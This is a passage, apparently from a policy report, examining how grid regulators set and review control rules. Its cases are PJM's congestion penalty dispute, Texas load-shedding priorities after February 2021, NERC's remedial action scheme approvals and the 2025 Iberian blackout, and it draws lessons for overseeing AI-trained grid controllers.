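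Citadel, an energy trading firm, objected. Traders can buy financial contracts that pay out when congestion costs rise, so they can profit from a high penalty. Still, Citadel made a reasonable argument that PJM had not shown how much more customers were paying. It also said that PJM had not proved that the market couldn't respond, and that suspending a published rule would create uncertainty.

FERC ruled in PJM's favor on 18 February, eighteen days after the complaint. For the rest of the outage, the price would be based on the cost of the stations in use, roughly as PJM's prices had been everywhere before 2019.

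Citadel took the case to a federal appeals court, arguing that the penalty had worked by speeding up the replacement of wires in the area, according to a summary by DeVita (2023) in *Appellate Update*. Some evidence supports this. Dominion, the local utility, upgraded two sections of another line between 28 March and 26 April 2022, and congestion fell. But while the dispute was under way, PJM reported Dominion's offer to bring the work forward, so the timing doesn't show whether high prices, the complaint or something else prompted the offer.

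In July 2023 the court upheld FERC's decision, with one of the three judges dissenting. Millett explained that FERC did not have to calculate the size of the price increase, because an increase that brought customers no benefit was unjust at any size. In the opinion, the court described its review of such matters as "highly deferential". The judges checked whether FERC had connected its evidence to its decision and did not decide whether $2,000 was the right number.

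The argument throughout the case was more about whether the price would encourage anyone to fix the shortage than about how dangerous the overloads were. This is natural in a rate dispute, but it means that even a weight that a regulator and a court had reviewed got little scrutiny as a measure of risk.

### The 2023 change

PJM wanted to avoid filing a complaint every time an upgrade caused the same problem. Discussions with stakeholders began in April 2022. In November, Kenney and Shah (2022), in *EPFSTF Update*, told a PJM committee that PJM had limited ability to change the default penalty once a long-term solution was under way. PJM filed a proposal in January 2023, and FERC accepted it, effective 21 March.

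The new rule lets PJM lower the penalty in certain circumstances. Leith-Yessian (2023), in *FERC Approves PJM Proposal to Reduce Congestion Penalty During Grid Upgrades*, reports PJM's argument that the penalty then burdened customers without helping them. PJM also had to update its operating manual to match. Two committees voted on the changes in May 2023, according to PJM's *Executive Summary Manual Changes* (2023).

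The change moved the main public debate from individual cases to the general rule. In 2022, Citadel could contest the suspension in a FERC proceeding about one peninsula. Under the 2023 rule, PJM decides whether an upgrade qualifies, and a company that disagrees has to challenge how PJM used authority it already has. This process is faster and probably better for customers during a two-year outage, but it makes the rule's wording more important.

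### What would carry over to a trained controller

A system operator could easily copy the procedure by listing the weights in a controller's reward function, stating who may change them and how, and filing the list with a regulator. Outsiders could then criticise the weights, as the market monitor did with PJM's penalties. The filing would also show who approved the weights, which the microgrid study left open.

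However, readers would learn less from the published number than from an optimiser's penalty. An optimiser accepts an excess only if nothing can relieve the line or relief costs more than P. Anyone with the power stations' offers, the demand and the network model could repeat the calculation and get the same result.

In practice, few outsiders have all of these. PJM told FERC that it shares its network models only with certain companies, and FERC decided not to require wider access. Operators can also make the software keep the flow on a line below its full rating, which changes when the penalty applies. XO Energy asked for more transparency about these settings, but the order does not require it. Even so, P accurately describes how the software chooses.

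For a trained controller, the weight shows only what the designers rewarded. The controller may not behave as the weight implies, especially in situations that were rare during training.

Suppose the designers set the penalty in the reward at $3,000, and the earlier case, where relief costs $2,400, comes up twice in 1,000 simulated hours. The controller should relieve the line, and it loses $30,000 − $24,000 = $6,000 each time it doesn't. If running the grid costs $1 million an hour, the two mistakes add $12,000 to a total of $1 billion, or about 0.001 per cent. That may be too little for the learning algorithm to correct, in which case the controller would act in this situation as if the weight were below $2,400, even though the published weight was $3,000.

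Publishing the weights would still help catch mistakes in the reward itself, like those in the competitions, because more people would read the formula. To find out whether the controller follows the formula, someone has to test its behaviour and publish the results as well.

One way is to put the controller in a simulated overload and raise the cost of relief step by step until the controller stops paying for it. The cost at which it stops is its effective penalty. Invented results might look like this:

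| Simulated situation | Penalty in the reward | Highest relief cost the controller pays |
|---|---|---|
| Main line, winter evening | $3,000 | $2,900 |
| Main line, summer afternoon | $3,000 | $2,700 |
| Rural line, neighbouring line out for repair | $3,000 | $900 |

An engineer would learn more from the last row than from the weight. The row would also give the AI practitioners something specific to fix, perhaps by adding more repair outages to the training data. A controller that only operates switches doesn't pay for relief, so the testers would have to vary something else, such as the number of switching operations needed.

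Such tests can't cover every situation, and a developer who knows them in advance can train the controller to pass them. A regulator could keep some of the tests secret, as the competition organisers did with their scenarios.

Another part of Order No. 844 already covers behaviour by requiring market operators to publish a monthly list of the power stations they committed after the day-ahead market for reasons other than minimising cost. The list gives the size, zone, start time and reason for each commitment, but not the station's name. PJM asked FERC to clarify which commitments it had to report, since its operators make the final decision. FERC answered that PJM must report a commitment even if an operator approved it on an automated recommendation, as long as the process behind that recommendation did not minimise total production costs.

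A similar list for a trained controller could include every action that an operator overrode, and actions that an operator approved although the published weights favoured another option. A conventional optimiser running alongside the controller could identify many of the latter. The list would help show whether operators were checking recommendations or just accepting them.

Publication also has disadvantages. If a power station's owner knows that P is $2,000 and that no other station can relieve the line, the owner has a reason to charge $1,999. Rules against abusing market power may limit this, but PJM's market monitor opposed wider release of the network models partly because of such concerns. Publishing the rural line's result could also show an attacker where the controller is weak. FERC let operators propose changes to the monthly list to protect grid security, and a regulator could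 receive the most sensitive test results in confidence.

Temporary changes would be harder to manage with a trained controller. PJM could announce a new penalty on a Friday and have the software use it on Monday, but the controller would generally need retraining, which could alter its behaviour on lines unrelated to the change. Notice of a new weight would therefore have to come with new test results, and the system operator would need another way to run that part of the grid until the results were ready.

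Someone would also have to read what is published. Citadel went to court over a penalty that affected wholesale prices. The weights in a controller that switches lines may never visibly affect anyone's bill, so no company would have the same financial reason to examine them. A regulator would probably have to assign someone to examine them, as PJM's market monitor does for the market.

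## The Texas outages of February 2021: who is disconnected first

Order No. 844 required market operators to publish the cost limits their software uses when protecting a power line. In February 2021, the Texas grid ran so short of power that its operators had to cut off customers. People rather than an AI system decided which ones, mostly through lists and plans they had drawn up beforehand.

### Three days of cuts

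An arctic front reached Texas in the second week of February. Power stations froze or ran short of gas just as people turned up their electric heating. The federal regulator, FERC, investigated the outages jointly with the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. Their report, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), found that ERCOT was missing an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation for over two days, nearly half of its record winter demand.

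The Texas grid normally runs at 60 hertz, but the shortage was pulling the frequency down. At 1:20 a.m. on Monday 15 February, ERCOT ordered a first cut of 1,000 megawatts of demand. Power stations kept failing, so it ordered another 1,000 at 1:45 and 3,000 more at 1:50. A minute later the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz, which started a nine-minute timer on the relays that protect generators. If the timer had run out, about 17,000 megawatts of generation would have disconnected, and the whole grid might have gone dark. The frequency rose back above 59.4 hertz after four minutes and 23 seconds. By 2 a.m. the cuts had reached 10,500 megawatts.

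The outages peaked at 20,000 megawatts and lasted nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. *Energy Inequality in Climate Hazards* (2022) puts the figure at nearly 4.3 million customers, and since one customer is often a whole household, the number of people may have been much higher. At least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

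The inquiry concluded that the operators were right to order the cuts. But ERCOT's orders specified only how many megawatts to cut.

### How utilities chose the circuits

The companies that run the local wires chose which circuits to disconnect. A circuit may serve a neighbourhood or a small town, and everyone on it normally loses power together.

Utilities exempted some circuits because they served critical loads. Texas rules defined these as loads crucial to public safety, including hospitals, police and fire stations, water plants and homes with life-sustaining equipment. Public-safety and industrial sites had to notify their utility to get this status, and ERCOT had no way of knowing that a site was critical if it didn't.

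Utilities also had to keep at least 25 per cent of demand on circuits with automatic relays, which disconnect customers if the frequency falls to 59.3 hertz or below. The frequency fell to 59.304 hertz that night. Operators try not to use these circuits for ordinary cuts, because disconnecting a circuit that is already off can't reduce demand in a sudden collapse.

The remaining circuits are supposed to take turns. If s is the share of demand that has to be off, r the share reserved for the relays and c the share on protected circuits, each remaining circuit is off for a fraction

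s / (1 − r − c)

of the time. According to FERC and NERC, s was between 14 and 28 per cent on 15 and 16 February. Let r be 25 per cent and c an invented 35 per cent. The remaining circuits would then be off for about 8 hours a day at the lower figure and 17 at the higher. If the utilities protected another 10 per cent of demand, the 17 hours would become 22.

Protecting one circuit therefore lengthens the outage for the others. An engineer can calculate by how much, but not whether the protection justifies the longer outages. The rotation worked badly because the utilities had planned for much smaller cuts, and they had to use some of the relay circuits as well. The city of Denton even cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations after it lost its gas supply.

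### Gas facilities missing from the lists

A gas compressor that uses 5 megawatts may look to a utility like any small factory. But if a 200-megawatt power station depends on it for gas, cutting it off saves 5 megawatts and loses 200. The shortage grows by 195 megawatts, and the utilities have to cut off more customers to cover it.

Avoiding this required knowledge that no single organisation had. The utility knows which circuit feeds the compressor, the gas company knows where the pipeline goes, the power station's owner knows which supplier the station depends on, and ERCOT knows how badly it needs the station. ERCOT didn't foresee the problem because, according to the inquiry, it doesn't carry out the cuts itself.

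Most of the gas production and processing sites that the inquiry surveyed had no protection from disconnection. One reason may be that the application form for critical status excluded "field services", which could have deterred even important production sites from applying. *Texas Establishes First of Its Kind Designation of Natural Gas Facilities* (2021) adds that some critical gas suppliers were not eligible.

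It is hard to tell how much the cuts reduced gas production, because storm damage also cut power to gas sites and the inquiry couldn't separate the two. In total, loss of power caused 23.5 per cent of the fall in production over the whole event (another passage of the inquiry's report gives 21.5). It accounted for 18.1 per cent of the lost production on the gas day that began on the morning of 14 February, though most of that day came before the first cuts. On 17 February, when production was lowest, the share was 21.6 per cent. Of the gas-fired generating units that had fuel problems, 60 per cent had them before ERCOT cut off anyone. The cuts probably made the gas shortage worse, but they didn't start it, and freezing did more harm.

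Some operators on the neighbouring grid, SPP, avoided the mistake by contacting gas companies during the emergency. They either left those companies' circuits on or checked that the sites had their own generators. This worked for cuts that lasted a few hours, but ERCOT's operators had only minutes to act.

### Which neighbourhoods lost power

Lee, Maron and Mostafavi (2022), in *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm*, analysed outages in Harris County, which includes Houston. Low-income and minority groups had significantly more extensive and longer outages, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign of inequality in how the blackouts were managed.

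The inquiry's account makes that reading less certain, because some customers lost power when ice brought down lines, not because a utility chose to disconnect their circuit. *Energy Inequality in Climate Hazards* compares the Texas outages with those after Hurricane Ida, on the grounds that managed outages can show how officials make decisions, while outages after a hurricane show how utilities restore power. The comparison is useful, but the Texas outages were partly managed and partly caused by storm damage.

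Power cuts can also be unequal without anyone intending to disadvantage the poor. Suppose one circuit serves a hospital and the expensive flats around it, while another serves a housing estate with no hospital. The utility protects the hospital, so the flats on its circuit keep their power and the estate loses it for longer. The estate's residents suffer the same cold as if the utility had chosen them deliberately. A utility that checked only its list of critical loads would not notice this inequality.

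### The new rules on critical gas facilities

Texas passed Senate Bill 3 in June 2021. The law created a committee to map the electricity supply chain, including the gas facilities that power stations depend on. It also required two regulators to work out which gas facilities are critical: the Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas despite its name, and the Public Utility Commission (PUC), which regulates electricity.

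Both adopted rules at the end of November 2021 or shortly after. Gas companies now have to send details of critical facilities to their utility and, in ERCOT's area, to ERCOT. The PUC's chairman, quoted by Hart Energy, claimed that utilities would know for the first time where the critical gas facilities were.

The next problem was that too many facilities counted as critical. In June 2022 the definition covered gas wells producing as little as 15,000 cubic feet a day, according to the instructions for the Railroad Commission of Texas' *Form CI-D, Acknowledgment of Critical Customer/Critical Gas Supplier Designation* (2022). The Texas Oil and Gas Association had warned in *New RRC Rules Will Ensure Essential Assets are Designated Critical* (2021) that keeping power on at every gas facility would be dangerous because it would divert power needed elsewhere. The warning is more credible because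 the association's members would gain from protection. Protecting more facilities means a larger c in the rotation formula.

The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Guidance Document for Power Delivery and Restoration During Energy Emergencies* therefore ranks gas facilities in three tiers. The first includes pipelines that directly supply power stations and wells producing at least 5 million cubic feet a day. The third includes wells producing less than 250,000 cubic feet a day. But the tiers aren't mandatory, and the commission expects each utility to develop its own criteria.

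The tiers also do not rank gas facilities against anything else. The Texas Administrative Code's *Reliability and Continuity of Service* requires a utility to give priority to critical gas facilities but lets it use its discretion between them and other critical loads. The utility still decides, for example, whether a compressor comes before a dialysis clinic. The rule also forbids utilities to neglect low-income areas, but it contains no test of whether emergency power cuts are distributed evenly.

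The Texas Utilities Code's *Involuntary and Voluntary Load Shedding* requires the PUC to set each utility's share of the cuts and to make utilities submit lists of their critical loads and their load-shedding plans. After a load-shedding event, the PUC may examine whether utilities followed their plans. A utility that followed an unfair plan could still pass that examination.

### The official value of an undelivered megawatt-hour

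Texas also has an official price for lost supply, which the PUC set at $35,685 per undelivered megawatt-hour on 29 August 2024, according to Utility Dive. (The American Public Power Association gives the figure as $35,000.) The price comes from a survey of customers and is higher than any value tested in an earlier study of generating reserves, which used a range of $5,000 to $30,000 (ERCOT, 2023).

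In the filing that contains Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024), ERCOT recommended using the study's average value of lost load for planning, including for the state's reliability standard. That average can help decide how much generation Texas should pay for, but not which circuits a utility should disconnect first, because it treats a megawatt-hour as worth the same in a nursing home as in an empty office.

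Using separate values for each type of customer could produce an order of disconnection that few people would defend. The slides for Brattle's *Value of Lost Load (VOLL) Study for the ERCOT Region* show very large values per megawatt-hour for small businesses, mainly because these businesses use so little electricity. For example, a nail salon that lost $200 in an hour without power, when it would have used 2 kilowatt-hours, would have a value of $100,000 per megawatt-hour. A household that would have used the same amount and put its loss at $10 would have a value of $5,000 per megawatt-hour. A controller that minimised the total loss would cut off twenty such households before one nail salon, even in a freeze.

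The arithmetic is correct, but money lost in an hour is a poor measure of harm when people are at risk of freezing. The Texas figure is also for a one-hour outage, but some homes in 2021 went without heat for days.

### Should a public authority set the order?

Any order of disconnection puts some people in danger to protect others. Those people didn't agree to it, and they can't switch to another company's wires. Knowing how the grid works doesn't settle whose safety should come first. So, the argument goes, the order should come from a body accountable to the public, such as a legislature, or a regulator that publishes a draft and has to answer objections. The argument is strongest against letting an investor-owned utility set the order. It is weaker against a city-owned utility or a cooperative, whose customers can at least vote.

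Texas already accepts this argument in the case of natural gas. When gas runs short, the Railroad Commission's order of priority requires homes, hospitals, schools and churches to be supplied first. Under the old version of the order, described by the Railroad Commission of Texas (2022), a gas company could use its own programme only with the commission's approval.

Regulators may not know enough about running a grid to decide who is disconnected first, but in 2021 the utilities didn't know enough either. Regulators can't tell which breaker feeds which clinic, and a list they write in an office could protect a compressor whose pipeline is already frozen. But while the gas rule was in draft, the Joint TDUs, a group of electric utilities, asked the Railroad Commission for criteria to judge how critical each facility was. The South Texas Electric Cooperative also wanted criteria for those who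 have to carry out the cuts.

Regulators can also rely on other people's expertise. In July 2026 the PUC ruled that a data centre must be able to drop its full load within 30 minutes in an emergency. Utility Dive reports that the commissioners largely adopted conditions ERCOT had proposed.

The other objection is that regulators are slow, and the gas order, which dated from 1973 and stayed in force until 2022, supports this. The South Texas Electric Cooperative noted that the state had needed emergency orders in February 2021. A bad official list could last longer than a utility's bad list, because changing the official one takes a public procedure.

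Slowness matters less for the parts of the decision that can be made in advance, such as whether nursing homes come before data centres. The legislature settled part of that question in 2025, when it made large non-critical users that connect to the transmission grid after that year subject to disconnection whenever the grid sheds load, as Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* explains. Which circuits are damaged and which compressors are running can change overnight, and the utility is best placed to find that out. A public authority could therefore rank the types of customer and limit how long any household goes without power, while utilities choose the circuits.

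European law lets a public body reject the engineers' list of high-priority users before an emergency, whereas Texas law provides for an examination afterwards. Under Regulation (EU) 2017/2196, the code on grid emergencies and restoration, the transmission system operator designs a defence plan that includes disconnecting customers, and lists the high-priority users and the terms for disconnecting them. The national regulator, or another body the country has chosen, must approve that list or the principles behind it, unless national law already settles the matter. The list covers "significant grid users", which are mostly power stations and large sites, so it doesn't settle the order in which ordinary streets are disconnected.

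### Training a controller on past outages

If AI practitioners train a controller to imitate the utilities' past choices, the records from February 2021 would lead it to treat most gas facilities as ordinary customers. They could also lead it to leave poor neighbourhoods without power for longer, the kind of inherited priority that Gazos and colleagues warn about.

Leaving income and ethnicity out of the data wouldn't prevent this, because a circuit's location reveals much of the same information. Adding records from ordinary years might not help either. *A data-driven approach to quantify disparities in power outages* (Bhattacharyya and Hastak, 2023) covers about five years of outages in 36 postcode areas served by one Midwestern utility, and reports significant differences between groups of areas even after adjusting for population density.

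A controller trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator would not copy past choices about whom to disconnect, but it would need a value for each customer's loss of power. If it used the single Texas figure for everyone, nothing in its objective would favor a nursing home over an office, while separate values might lead it to keep the power on at the nail salon.

A safer design would leave the ranking out of the training. The controller would take the current list of critical loads as an input and choose only among the circuits that the authority's ranking allows it to disconnect. When a gas company registers a new compressor, the utility would update the list without retraining the controller.

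An outside vendor may have trouble building this, because the Texas rule bars utilities from releasing details of critical gas facilities unless the PUC or the facility's operator agrees. Practitioners might have to develop the controller with made-up facility data and leave the final tests to the utility's engineers, who can see the real data. The engineers could simulate the night of 15 February and measure how many megawatts of generation the controller's power cuts would disable. They could also add up the hours each neighbourhood spends without power, but the regulator would have to decide how large a difference between neighbourhoods is acceptable.

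## Remedial action schemes and the 2025 Iberian blackout: who approves where automatic control acts

During the Texas emergency, people chose most of the circuits to disconnect, while automatic relays were ready to act if the frequency fell further. The designers of an automatic control must decide long in advance where it will act and what will trigger it. In North America, the owners of some automatic controls need another organisation's approval before putting them into service. In Spain, the main rule on how power plants should help control voltage dated from 2000 and was still in force when the grid collapsed on 28 April 2025. Neither case involved a controller trained with machine learning.

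### What a remedial action scheme does

A remedial action scheme is an automatic control that disconnects power stations, customers or lines when preset conditions occur. Suppose two lines, each able to carry 600 megawatts, connect a 900-megawatt power station to the grid. If one fails, the other would have to carry all 900. A scheme could monitor both lines and cut the station's output by 300 megawatts as soon as either one fails.

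Without the scheme, the (N-1) criterion would limit the station to 600 megawatts, so the scheme lets the owner sell up to 300 more. It also exposes everyone else on the grid to new risks. If a faulty sensor triggers the scheme, the grid loses 300 megawatts unnecessarily. If the scheme fails to act when one line opens, the other overloads, and the overload may spread to other companies' lines.

### Approval before a scheme enters service

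The North American rule is reliability standard PRC-012-2, set out in NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023). FERC approved it in September 2017 in its order *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017), and it took effect on 1 January 2021. It appears to be the current version, since *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), an August 2026 briefing from the body that monitors compliance in Texas, still listed it and showed no successor among the standards due to take effect later.

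The procedure starts with the scheme's owner, which may be a transmission company, a power station or a local distribution company. The owner has to send a file to the reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees the security of the grid across a wide area. Among other things, the file must contain:

- the scheme's location, the conditions that trigger it and the actions it takes
- its detection logic and settings
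- a summary of the studies behind the design
- the effect on the grid if any single part of the scheme malfunctioned
- an evaluation showing that it doesn't interfere with other schemes or protection equipment
- the way the owner will test it

The coordinator then has four full calendar months to go through a checklist and reply in writing, unless the two sides agree on another schedule. It can invite others to take part, but they have no vote. If the coordinator finds a reliability problem, the owner has to resolve it before using the scheme. Either side may suggest a solution, but the coordinator has the final say. Owners need the same approval to change how a scheme functions or to retire it.

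NERC chose the reliability coordinator because it has the widest view of the grid and is unlikely to have a stake in the scheme. An owner may want a scheme for economic reasons, as in the example, and may not see the risks it creates elsewhere. NERC also recommends a review panel with experts in planning, operations, protection, telecommunications and equipment. These reviewers are all domain experts, as are most of the people who design such schemes. The standard therefore divides authority between those who own the scheme and those who don't, whereas Gazos and colleagues let a microgrid's own design team choose between central and local control.

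### Checks after approval

Approval doesn't end the owner's duties, and the standard sets a time limit for each later check.

| Check | Who does it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate whether the scheme still works and avoids clashes with others | Planning coordinator | At least every five years |
| Analyse each operation, or failure to operate | Owner | Within 120 days |
| Submit a plan to correct a deficiency | Owner | Within six months |
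| Test the scheme | Owner | At least every six years, or twelve for limited-impact schemes |
| Update the database of schemes | Reliability coordinator | At least every twelve months |

After each operation, the owner must determine whether conditions justified triggering the scheme, whether it responded as designed, whether it solved the problem, and whether it had unintended or harmful effects. A scheme can respond as designed and still do harm, so the owner has to check its effects as well as its response.

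A limited-impact scheme is one that cannot contribute to a cascade, a voltage collapse or a similar problem, whether it acts by mistake or fails to act. The reliability coordinator decides which schemes qualify. It also accepts schemes from an older category used in the western grid, which excluded any scheme whose failure could cause the loss of 300 megawatts of demand or 1,000 megawatts of generation.

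The intervals for evaluating and testing schemes are long. Planning coordinators had until 2026 to complete the first five-year evaluations of existing schemes, and according to Coyne the first round of tests is due by 1 January 2027, more than nine years after FERC approved the standard. NERC acknowledges that some regions used to test more often, and says the longer intervals balance the cost of testing against the risk of hidden faults. Such intervals may be reasonable for a few relays with fixed settings, whose behaviour changes little unless a part fails.

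### Voltage control in Spain

The voltage on an alternating-current grid depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without delivering net energy. A high-voltage line that carries little current produces reactive power, which pushes the voltage up. Generators can bring the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, and so can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect as needed. Under dynamic voltage control, a plant absorbs more reactive power as the voltage rises and less as it falls.

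Spain had different rules for different plants. Conventional plants, such as gas and nuclear stations, had to keep their reactive power in line with a reference value at least 75 per cent of the time. The requirement did not specify how plants should respond to fast changes, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation of the official inquiry by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators. Plants also faced no economic consequence for missing the target.

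According to an expert quoted by Science Media Centre España, compliance depended on hourly samples. A plant could therefore miss its reference for six hours a day, including the one hour that mattered, and still comply. (pv magazine describes the failing as output below 75 per cent of the required amount, but ENTSO-E's presentation makes clear that the figure is a share of time.)

Most wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed proportional to their output. For example, if a solar plant absorbs 20 megavars of reactive power while producing 100 megawatts, it absorbs only 10 megavars when its output falls to 50 megawatts, even if the voltage is rising and the grid needs it to absorb 40.

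EPRI (2025), a US electricity research institute, noted that Spain had required voltage control capability for many years but had not used it. In a statement carried by Strategic Energy Europe, renewable energy associations said that renewables "were not legally allowed" to take part in voltage control. These claims can both be true if plants were required to have the capability but were not permitted to use it.

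Public authorities set the rules for voltage control on the Spanish grid, which EPRI traces to Operating Procedure 7.4 of 2000 and a royal decree of 2007. Together with the practice of switching reactors by hand, these rules determined the grid's voltage control points and left out most wind and solar plants.

### The blackout of 28 April 2025

The voltage in Spain began to vary noticeably at 10:30 that morning. Later, power started to oscillate across the grid, and the French and Spanish operators damped the oscillations with measures from a joint protocol. These measures also reduced the load on some lines, which raised the voltage, though it was still within the permitted range. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the oscillations pulled the voltage down, and had not reconnected them. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was in service.

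ENTSO-E gives this sequence for what followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A generator's transformer trips, and 355 megawatts of wind and solar power in Granada disconnect |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts of solar power in Badajoz disconnect |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts of wind and solar power disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The frequency falls and the peninsula loses synchronism with the rest of Europe |
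| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnect |

The three generation losses totalled 2,010 megawatts, about 8 per cent of the 25,638 megawatts of demand that Spain lost, according to Digital Substation. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose and more plants disconnected. Spain's upper voltage limit on its main lines was 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. Meyer-Tien explains in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that Spanish generators could switch themselves off at 435 or 440 kilovolts, at most five kilovolts above that limit.

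Some plants disconnected because of their own protection settings. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings either violated the requirements or did not suit the system's needs. An owner that sets its plant to switch off early protects its equipment but leaves other plants to deal with the rising voltage.

Spain and Portugal also had automatic load shedding, which worked but could not stop the collapse. Load shedding corrects a shortage of generation. It does not lower a high voltage, and it may raise the voltage further by reducing the load on the lines. The scheme would have passed a check of whether it did what its designers intended.

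Operators couldn't have intervened in time either, because connecting the remaining reactors took longer than the 24 seconds between the first disconnection in the table and the loss of the lines to France and Morocco. Leaving reactors to human operators was also a choice of control point. It had worked until 12:32 that day, while connecting reactors still helped to steady the voltage.

UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the inquiry's finding that the grid would not have stayed synchronised even with much more inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning generators to changes in frequency. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports simulations in the final report suggesting that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Portugal had its power back at 0:22 and Spain at 4:00.

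### Who answers for the rule

The expert panel that investigated the blackout attributed it to a combination of factors and declined to assign liability. The panel's 49 members came from system operators, regional coordination centres and regulators, and its two leaders worked for the Austrian and Hungarian system operators. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists one member from the Spanish system operator, Red Eléctrica, and three from the Spanish regulator, the CNMC.

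The companies have been less cautious. El Món's *La CNMC sanciona a Naturgy, Iberdrola, Endesa y Repsol por el apagón* reports that the utilities accuse Red Eléctrica of having known about the voltage problems, while Red Eléctrica blames power stations that did not meet their obligations. Soon after the blackout, Red Eléctrica (2025) maintained that the plants it had scheduled were enough to provide dynamic voltage control.

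Red Eléctrica has a point, since some conventional plants did miss their reactive power reference. But the requirement set no standard for a fast response, so a plant could have complied and still reacted too slowly. The renewable plants have a good defence against the charge that they didn't regulate voltage, but that defence doesn't excuse plants whose protection settings broke the requirements.

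Red Eléctrica also blames the regulator, the CNMC, for not updating procedure 7.4 sooner. Cándido reports in *Spain's competition regulator adds renewables sector to sanctioning proceedings for 2025 blackout* that Red Eléctrica's president, Beatriz Corredor, accused the CNMC of a conflict of interest. The CNMC's head, Cani Fernández, denied that it had shelved the update and said there were enough mechanisms to control the voltage.

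Corredor has an interest in saying this, but the concern is legitimate. The CNMC approves the operating procedure and also decides whether companies broke the rules. The more blame the old procedure deserves, the worse the CNMC looks, so it is awkward for the CNMC to judge how companies behaved under that procedure.

The CNMC opened its first proceedings on 17 April 2026 and had opened 66 within weeks. González (2026), in *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout*, quotes the CNMC's statement that the proceedings do not in themselves attribute the cause of the blackout to anyone. The most serious case concerns how Red Eléctrica scheduled power stations and could bring a fine of up to 60 million euros, according to Renascença's *Espanha. Supervisor responsabiliza Red Eléctrica por falha grave no apagão* (2026). By December, El Español's *La CNMC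 ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported three "very serious" cases, against Red Eléctrica's parent company, a nuclear operator and Iberdrola.

The first proposed fines are for minor infringements, with a maximum of 600,000 euros each (Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026)). According to an earlier article, Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026), the regulator expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and is leaving the case of Red Eléctrica, the system operator, for last. Whether Red Eléctrica broke the law will therefore still be undecided nearly two years after the blackout. The oil companies Repsol and Moeve announced compensation claims for 175 million and 50 million euros, but González notes that claimants had trouble working out whom to sue.

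Spain changed the rule itself much faster, updating procedure 7.4 on 12 June 2025 so that renewable plants could contribute to voltage control. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) gives 17 March 2026 as the date of full implementation. The panel also recommended changes to protection settings, as well as defence plans that can cope with fast voltage changes.

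Meanwhile, Red Eléctrica relied more on gas-fired plants to stabilise the grid. The company estimates that its operations since the blackout have cost 666 million euros, El Món reports. The CNMC then cut Red Eléctrica's incentive payment for running the grid in 2025 by 84 per cent and cited the surge in gas use and poor forecasts, according to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026). An incentive payment works much like a reward function, and this one may have penalised the caution needed after the blackout.

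### RAND's simulations of operators with AI

The Spanish plants affected one another through the voltage on shared lines, but controllers can also do this through the people who have to respond to them. RAND, a US research organisation, ran thousands of simulations of a working power grid while increasing the number of grid operators that used AI. The grid performed well at first, but once a "critical mass" of operators had AI, its overall performance began to decline.

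RAND's explanation is that operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions. Those without it struggled to understand the unexpected actions and to respond as the grid's performance began to swing. Suppose an operator's AI relieves a line by splitting a substation in a way nobody has tried before. A neighboring operator sees the flow on its own lines jump, doesn't know why, and corrects for it. The first operator's AI then reacts to the correction.

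RAND's account gives no figures for the critical mass or the decline in performance, and doesn't specify how performance was measured, so a regulator couldn't use it to set a limit on AI. The result must also depend on how the simulation represents operators without AI. The grid might behave differently if these operators knew their neighbours' plans in advance, or if every operator used AI.

Still, a company that tests only its own controller could easily miss the result. In a separate model of one very cold week in Europe, RAND found that AI control of heating and cooling in buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10 per cent. A company that saw such a benefit in its own tests would have little reason to look for harm elsewhere. RAND recommends that power companies report any use of AI in the electricity system, which would at least show a reviewer how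 many controllers are interacting.

### The argument for an outside reviewer

NERC's reasons for using the reliability coordinator also apply to trained controllers. A control point affects more than the grid of the organisation that chose it. That organisation sees mainly its own equipment and may profit from a design that puts risk on others. Someone who sees the wider grid and gains nothing from the design should therefore approve it.

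This argument depends on information and incentives, so it holds even if practitioners and domain experts work together perfectly on the design. A joint team at one company could agree on every weight and still not know that a neighbouring company has just installed a controller that reacts to the same line.

Outside review can delay a useful scheme by four months, and the reviewer will know less about the design than the people who built it. The reviewer could also keep demanding studies, since nobody blames a reviewer for a scheme that never entered service. PRC-012-2 reduces this risk because the reviewer is the reliability coordinator, which also has to keep the grid secure without the scheme.

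Spain shows a more serious limitation of outside approval. Public bodies had approved the rules on reactive power, but the grid then changed as wind and solar power grew. Evaluations every five years, like those in PRC-012-2, would have required someone to decide five times between 2000 and 2025 whether the rules still suited the grid, though the evaluators might have given the same answer each time. The standard itself wouldn't have applied, even in North America, because a plant's ordinary voltage control is not a remedial action scheme.

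### Reviewing a controller that changes

PRC-012-2 suits a scheme with fixed logic because the scheme's owner can list every trigger and action for a protection engineer to check, which the owner of a neural network can't do.

The standard's failure tests also cover only problems that start with a broken component. A trained controller can take a bad action even when every sensor and processor is working, because the situation was rare in its training data. None of the five kinds of expertise that NERC recommends for a review panel covers machine learning, so the panel would need an AI practitioner who did not help build the controller.

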